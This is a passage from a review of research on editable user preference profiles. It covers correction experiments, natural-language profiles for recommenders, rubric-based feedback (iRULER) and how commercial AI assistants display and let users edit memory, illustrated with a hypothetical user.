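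Corrections helped most when the program had few choices to learn from. Wojtowicz and colleagues plotted learning curves under the original settings, refitting the models as the number of choices grew from 1 to 19. Accuracy stayed almost flat with the random projection and rose steadily with the named dimensions. Adding corrections clearly improved accuracy at first, but the gain shrank as choices accumulated and had nearly disappeared by the end. The paper doesn't specify whether a model fitted on three choices used the corrections to those three or to all 20. If it used all 20, the early gain would be larger than a real user would see.

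An early lead would be useful, since many users make few comparisons. But corrections take effort. Each participant responded to 60 statements over 20 choices, and the researchers didn't test whether spending that time on more choices would have improved the predictions just as much.

In a simulation, 20 choices revealed little about people's preferences even under ideal conditions. The researchers simulated people who cared about only two or three of the ten dimensions. When these people only made choices, the model with named dimensions predicted 59% of their choices on dilemmas and 65% on films. Corrections raised accuracy on dilemmas to about 62 to 64%. Choosing levels helped more there (5.7 points) than affirming and removing (3.7), while the reverse was true for real participants. The simulated people made mistakes at random, but the researchers suggest that real people may consistently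 overstate some preferences and understate others, producing errors that averaging can't remove.

### Profiles that people liked but that predicted no better

After the 20 choices, each participant in the two correction groups compared two profiles of themselves. Both were bar charts of the named dimensions, one based on choices and corrections and the other on choices alone. Each chart showed the five highest and five lowest of the ten dimensions, so both contained the same names and differed only in the order and length of the bars. Participants rated which profile seemed more accurate on a six-point scale, from much better for one to much better for the other. In the next table, a positive number means they preferred the profile with corrections.

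Each participant also saw two predictions, one from each model, for pairs they hadn't already judged where possible, and rated the accuracy of each out of six. The last column gives the difference between these ratings. The accuracy gains are for the original settings because the program used those for the profiles and predictions that participants saw.

| Domain and group | Accuracy gain | Preference for the corrected profile | Higher rating for its prediction |
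|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +1.1 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, affirm or remove | +0.1 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, choose a level | +0.5 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

All the preferences and rating differences were statistically significant. People liked the corrected profiles about twice as much on films as on dilemmas, although the corrections helped accuracy less on films. Wojtowicz and colleagues highlight the group that affirmed or removed statements about films, where accuracy didn't improve even after the search for better settings. Their figures imply a margin of error of about 1.4 points around the −0.7 change in accuracy, so the experiment probably didn't miss a sizable gain. With the original settings, the group that chose levels for films also liked the corrected profiles more, though accuracy didn't improve.

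The simplest explanation is familiarity. Someone who has just affirmed "You love emotional depth" several times will probably recognise a profile with emotional depth at the top, because it repeats what they told the system. It would look right to them even if it were unrelated to what they watch. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite research in which people readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, so affirming a plausible reason may not require much insight.

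Another possible explanation is that the corrected profile describes the person more accurately, but their choices depend on things that no profile includes. A person may know their general taste in films well and still pick something else tonight because they are tired or have already seen the better film. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because nobody has an independent record of what the participants really like.

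When Ruth affirms a statement about emotional depth, the system changes a weight on a direction in an embedding, and that direction may also not match what she means by emotional depth. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked each direction by comparing it with the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring options on that dimension. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was 0.78 for dilemmas and 0.61 for films. The looser match between name and direction might be one reason corrections helped less on films, although this check is indirect.

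Chen, Zheng and Zhu found a similar mismatch in PRISM. People who rated an attribute as important tended to favour answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on a measure designed to capture the attribute by counting features of the text.

The ratings of predictions are weaker evidence than the comparison of profiles. Each person rated only one prediction from each model, and the two predictions were for different pairs of options. The interface also highlighted the predicted option before the person gave a rating, which could make that option seem more plausible. A cleaner test would have asked people to choose before they saw the prediction. The ratings are still some evidence. In the group that only made choices, where the accuracy gains were also large, people rated predictions from the named dimensions higher than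 those from the random projection, by 1.46 points on dilemmas and 2.17 points on films.

The film results mean that designers of editable profiles can't treat user satisfaction as proof of a better profile. Ryan and colleagues' personas matched what users had asked for without improving predictions, and this can evidently also happen when users correct the inferences themselves.

The experiments are also a limited test of whether people can correct a profile. Participants responded to three statements at a time, straight after the choice that prompted them. They saw the whole profile only at the end and couldn't change it. Before starting, they had learned what the dimensions meant by answering five practice questions, and were told when they were wrong. A user who finds "social harmony" on a settings page wouldn't have had this training.

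### Dimensions for a language model's answers

Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran the program on wines and on answers written by language models, but didn't test either set of dimensions with people. The language models' answers are the closest case to the written profiles that other systems use. The program's 15 dimensions for the answers include conciseness, structure, actionability, clarity, emotional resonance, depth and formality.

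These dimensions looked much weaker than the others on measures that don't require any users:

| Domain | Options in the collection | Dimensions | Variation covered | Average independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 300 | 10 | 15.1% | 0.88 |
| Films | 100 | 10 | 14.6% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 100 | 15 | 17.2% | 0.90 |
| Language model answers | 50 | 15 | 6.2% | 0.54 |

Independence is the share of one dimension's variation that the other dimensions can't account for. For "practicality" it was only 0.38, which isn't surprising because the list also has "actionability" and "efficiency". This overlap makes corrections harder to interpret. If Ruth affirms "practicality" and removes "actionability", the two responses largely cancel out, even if she had a real distinction in mind.

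The 6.2% figure may make the dimensions look worse than they are. It measures variation between any two answers in the collection, including answers to different questions. Much of that variation is probably about subject matter, which doesn't matter when a user compares two answers to the same question. Fifty answers are also a small sample for 15 dimensions. The low figure gives reason to doubt that the results for films and dilemmas carry over to language models, but it doesn't show that they don't.

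Other work suggests that short descriptions can capture much of what matters in these answers. Movva and colleagues looked for features in the difference between two responses to the same prompt, which cancels out most of the subject matter. Averaged over their data sets, predictions from these features beat guessing by 84% as much as a model using the full embeddings did, and by 67% as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. Only about four features were active in a typical comparison. These figures are for choices pooled from many people, and no user corrected the features or the weights.

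Movva and colleagues also found that the useful features depend on where the answers come from. In PRISM, where 21 different models wrote the answers, the features were mostly about tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In another data set, a single model wrote answers meant to express diverse values, and the features were mostly about content, such as whether an answer recommended sustainable options. A list based on fifty answers from one source could easily leave out features that matter in another.

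Users' corrections might be more useful if the statements were more concrete. Chen, Zheng and Zhu report that, in PRISM, people whose written feedback asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length when they rated responses, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. For shorter answers, this held even when the request came from an earlier conversation. People's initial importance scores for broad attributes didn't predict how much length mattered to them. On this evidence, Ruth's "prefers answers under 100 words" may be a better statement to correct than "You value conciseness", but neither study compared the two.

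## How people read and edit written profiles

To inspect and correct a profile, a person has to understand it, notice when a claim in it is wrong, change that claim without changing the others, and see the system behave differently afterwards. Someone can manage one of these and fail at the next, so an experiment that tests one doesn't show whether people can do the rest.

### Ruth corrects her profile

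Suppose Ruth opens a settings page and finds either her persona paragraph or her five preference statements. Both get answer length wrong, because she wants short answers only to practical questions. The paragraph also wrongly calls her "thrifty", but she repairs things because she hates waste, not to save money.

A profile may be harder to understand than it looks. Ruth knows what "practical" means, but not how a language model will apply it. "Prefers exact figures to general advice" is more definite, though she might wonder whether it covers dates as well as prices. *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation (2024)* reports that models without special training did not always write readable profiles and did not write brief ones. A researcher could test Ruth's understanding by asking her which of two answers the profile predicts she would choose.

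How easily a reader notices a mistake depends on where it is. "Thrifty" is easy to miss because it comes right after "practical", which is true. The list has no such word, but only because its content is different. The mistake about length has its own line in the list, so Ruth can check it against her past choices, but "prefers answers under 100 words" may still look right to her until she remembers the care home. A fair test would plant known errors in both versions and count how many of them people found and how many true claims they rejected.

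The length claim is easier to change in the list. Ruth can rewrite it as "Prefers answers under 100 words to practical questions" without changing the other four statements. In the paragraph, the length limit shares a sentence with her preferred tone, so a careless deletion could remove both. She can easily delete "and thrifty", but the paragraph would still describe someone who prefers repairs, and a model may infer thrift from that.

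Ruth could test the edit by asking about the care home again. She would need to ask several times, because a model's answers vary between attempts and one longer answer would be weak evidence. She would also have to check that answers about carpets were still short. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested real people's corrections by their effect on predicted choices about dilemmas and films, but much of the other research on edits uses simulated users.

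### Adding a preference to a paragraph

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether editing a paragraph-long user profile changes what a system recommends, using film and television reviews from Amazon and hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. The models date from 2019 and 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

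1. A program takes one keyword from each of a user's reviews, such as "pool", and ranks the keywords.
2. A small Llama or Mistral model reads five reviews for each of the top five keywords and writes a connected profile of up to 200 tokens.
3. GPT-2, fine-tuned on such profiles, predicts how the user would rate a film or hotel. It has no identification number for the user, so it knows only what the profile contains.

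The ranking uses the formula

U(f) = |r(f)| × cov(f) × sig(f).

Here r(f) is the user's average rating of items with keyword f, on a scale from −1 to 1, cov(f) is the share of the user's items that have the keyword, and sig(f) is a measure of statistical strength that can't exceed 2. If a user mentions pools in 8 of 40 reviews with an average rating of 0.5, and sig(f) is 2, the score is 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2. Breakfast, in 4 reviews with an average of 0.8 and the same sig(f), would score 0.16 and rank lower.

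The table compares the resulting predictions with those of two ordinary recommenders. Matrix factorization gives every user and item a vector that people can't read. The numbers are root mean squared errors for ratings of 1 to 5 stars, so lower is better.

| Method | Films and television | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending what most people rate | 1.505 | 1.277 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.925 | 0.786 |
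| Profile written by Llama 2 | 0.944 | 0.804 |
| Profile written by Mistral | 0.941 | 0.804 |

Replacing the vector with a readable paragraph increased the error by less than 0.02 stars. The profile starts as a ranked list of five keywords, so Ramos and colleagues could easily have trained a version on the list itself, but they tested only the prose.

Each editing test used one feature, such as comedy, and 200 users whose profiles did not mention it. Mistral rewrote each profile to say that the user liked the feature. The recommender then ranked 200 items, half of which had the feature. The share of top-ten items with the feature rose for every feature and in every sample, without retraining.

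This is good evidence that a system can respond to an added preference, but no person made the edits. Mistral could also have changed other parts of a profile while adding the new preference, and the test didn't measure whether the user's existing preferences still had the same effect. Adding dislikes worked less well. The average rating in both data sets was 4 out of 5, so most profiles contained only things the user liked, and GPT-2 had few examples of dislikes to learn from.

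In a separate test, Ramos and colleagues had five master's students read 50 profiles from each data set and answer four yes-or-no questions about them. The students judged 95% of the film profiles and 92% of the hotel profiles fluent, and 90% and 87% relevant to the reviews they were based on. Conciseness scored lowest, at 75% and 72%, and the students complained of repetition. They were reading about strangers, so the test covers whether people understand the profiles but not whether they can spot mistakes in their own.

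### The same preferences as text and as a table

Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, come close to the comparison that most of this research lacks. They represent users' preferences as free-form text profiles, then have a language model turn those profiles into a table of named features. Because the table comes from the text, both versions start from the same evidence about the user.

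Researchers found that a compact, readable table kept most of the text's power to predict preferences. This suggests that connected prose adds fairly little to prediction beyond the separate features it describes. The table did lose some predictive power, so the result doesn't suggest that splitting improves prediction.

The table is at a disadvantage because it is converted from the text, so its features can include only what the text already contains. A list inferred directly from a user's choices might include something the text left out. A table is also not quite a list of preference statements, because a feature such as "brevity" would be as imprecise as EXACT's "Concise".

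Cruz and colleagues also compared both forms with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from the choices of people with similar records. Predictions from text were much better than those from collaborative filtering when a user had little history, and stayed competitive as the history grew. Combining the record of choices, the text and the table gave the best results. This may be because the text and the table contain different information, but combining predictions can also help when methods make different errors with the same information. The comparison measured prediction, not whether people would find the table easier to correct.

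### People who write their own criteria

A user who can't judge a statement in the abstract may be able to judge it after seeing its effect on a text. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which people write a rubric, a table of criteria with a description of each level of quality. The user gives each criterion a weight, and GPT-4.1 scores a draft on every criterion. The user can click a score to see why the draft reached that level and not another, and can ask for edits that would raise the score.

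The two main experiments compared three kinds of feedback. One group received an overall score and a general written comment. Another received a rubric with a score for each criterion but no explanations. The third used the full iRULER system. In one experiment, 48 students (16 per group) revised essays using a rubric that the researchers supplied. In the other, 36 participants (12 per group) designed rubrics from scratch and received feedback based on a rubric for judging rubrics.

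| Measure | Prose comment | Rubric without explanations | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the essay, scored with the rubric (out of 100) | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Improvement in the essay, scored without it (out of 100) | 16.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 |
| Quality of the finished rubric (out of 100) | 78.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 |
| Helpfulness when revising an essay (−3 to 3) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Helpfulness when designing a rubric (−3 to 3) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

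The full system produced significantly better essays and rubrics than the prose comment. It also did significantly better than the rubric without explanations on the finished rubrics and on one of the two essay scores. People did not reliably find separate criteria alone more helpful. Participants designing rubrics gave the version without explanations the lowest average rating, and Bai and colleagues suggest that scores without reasons are frustrating.

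The rubric quality scores should be treated with caution because the same rubric for judging rubrics supplied both the feedback and the final score. iRULER's users could also adopt a complete rubric written by GPT-4.1 with one click, so some of the gain may reflect the model's ability to meet its own standard. The essay scores are more reliable because two experienced writing tutors marked 96 of the essays, and their marks agreed closely with the model's rubric-based totals.

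Participants didn't report feeling significantly more in control with iRULER in either experiment. Bai and colleagues nevertheless list control among its benefits when they introduce the system. Being able to change a criterion may not be enough to make people feel in control of the result.

The most relevant evidence for editable profiles comes from a small study in which six people wrote a rubric, applied it to a text and then returned to the rubric. They repeated this cycle 1.9 times on average before they were satisfied. One participant found that the criterion for organization also penalized grammar and decided to limit it to structure. Another said that using a new rubric immediately exposed its flaws. Bai and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which evaluators added, split and revised their criteria as they saw more examples.

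Ruth might correct her profile in the same way. After reading a 70-word answer about the care home, she would see that her limit was too broad and could split it into one preference for practical questions and another for family decisions. However, the study had six participants and no comparison group, and the participants were refining criteria they had written themselves, which is a different task from finding mistakes in a model's inferences about them. Some found the process tiring because they had to judge the rubric and the writing at the same time.

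### What assistants show their users

Widely used assistants already keep written records of their users, which can include facts and projects as well as preferences. Companies display these records in different ways.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved entries. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that began replacing the list in June 2026, which combines information from many conversations in the background and displays a summary. OpenAI made the change because saved entries became outdated, whereas the new system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to a statement about the past once the trip is over.

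According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user can highlight part of the summary and type a correction. Users can also switch back to the list where that option is available. The summary leaves out some of the information ChatGPT can use, so an answer may be based on a mistake that doesn't appear in the summary.

Anthropic instead moved away from Claude's older memory, a summary that the system updated every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* introduced a list of short files, one for each topic, which users can read, edit or delete. A topic is still broader than a single preference statement. If one file contained all of Ruth's writing preferences, deleting it would remove the true ones along with the false one, so she would have to edit the file instead.

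Google has offered memory both as separate entries and as a summary. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes entries, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", that users can edit or delete. Google's help pages also explain how to view and manage a memory summary. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change.

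Some ChatGPT users have objected to losing separate memory entries. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user says they relied on the entries as "a lightweight configuration layer". In *Memory Summary cannot replace Saved Memories for creative work*, another worries that a summary could reinterpret a story or character in ways its author didn't intend. These complaints come from people who cared enough to post, so they don't show what most users prefer.

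Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's includes a test of whether people correct one display more easily than the other. None of the academic studies described so far showed the same people a list and a paragraph with the same content, or asked people to correct a commercial assistant's memory.

### What a long list costs

A person can read a list of five statements in a few seconds, but an assistant can collect far more over several years. ChatGPT's controls for saved entries can include search, sorting and automatic prioritization, which a list as short as Ruth's wouldn't need. Sorting the list for the reader probably shouldn't change the order of the statements in the prompt, since reordering them lowered PROSE's scores.

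Lengthening a profile also brings diminishing returns. When Ramos and colleagues increased the number of keywords behind each profile from one to five, each added keyword reduced the prediction error by less than the one before. They warn that too many low-ranked features could add noise. They also note that a wordy profile takes more effort to read, which is a problem for prose as well.

An edit can look successful but fail because the list contains a near-duplicate of the edited statement. Suppose Ruth's list also contains "Likes brief answers", with the same weight of 0.5 as the other statements. The table shows the predicted chance that she chooses the long answer about the care home, using the weighted sum from the earlier example.

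| Statements about length on the list | Total for the long answer | Total for the short answer | Chance of choosing the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Under 100 words" and "Likes brief answers" | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| "Likes brief answers" alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 73% |

Ruth chose the long answer. If she deletes "Prefers answers under 100 words" and doesn't notice the other statement, the system still can't predict her choice better than a coin toss. She may conclude that the system ignored her edit. A program could merge duplicates, as PREDICT and PROSE do, but a merged statement may be less precise than the one she would have kept.

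Contradictions often arise because a statement was true when the system recorded it but no longer is. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's explanation that saved memories could conflict, and one of the memories in OpenAI's example is "I'm training for a marathon." If a list has no dates, the user can't tell from it which of two conflicting entries is newer. A system that continually updates a summary can resolve the conflict without the user's help, but it can do so wrongly, and the user may then have no separate entry to delete.

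Even a correct statement has no effect if the model doesn't follow it. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's internal tests, ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. The tests measured remembered preferences, not edits, but if ChatGPT fails to follow a remembered preference in more than a quarter of cases, some corrections will probably appear to do nothing.

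An edit can also fail because the same information exists somewhere else. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory from ChatGPT completely to delete the entry, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in files or connected apps. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but leaves the source in place. Deleting a conversation with Claude doesn't delete the memories that came from it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, so the user has to remove those separately.

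If Ruth corrects her length preference and the next answer about her father is still too short, the model may not have applied the new statement, a near-duplicate may have outweighed it, or an old chat may still contain the request for short answers. ChatGPT can list sources below an answer, which might reveal the old chat, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the response.
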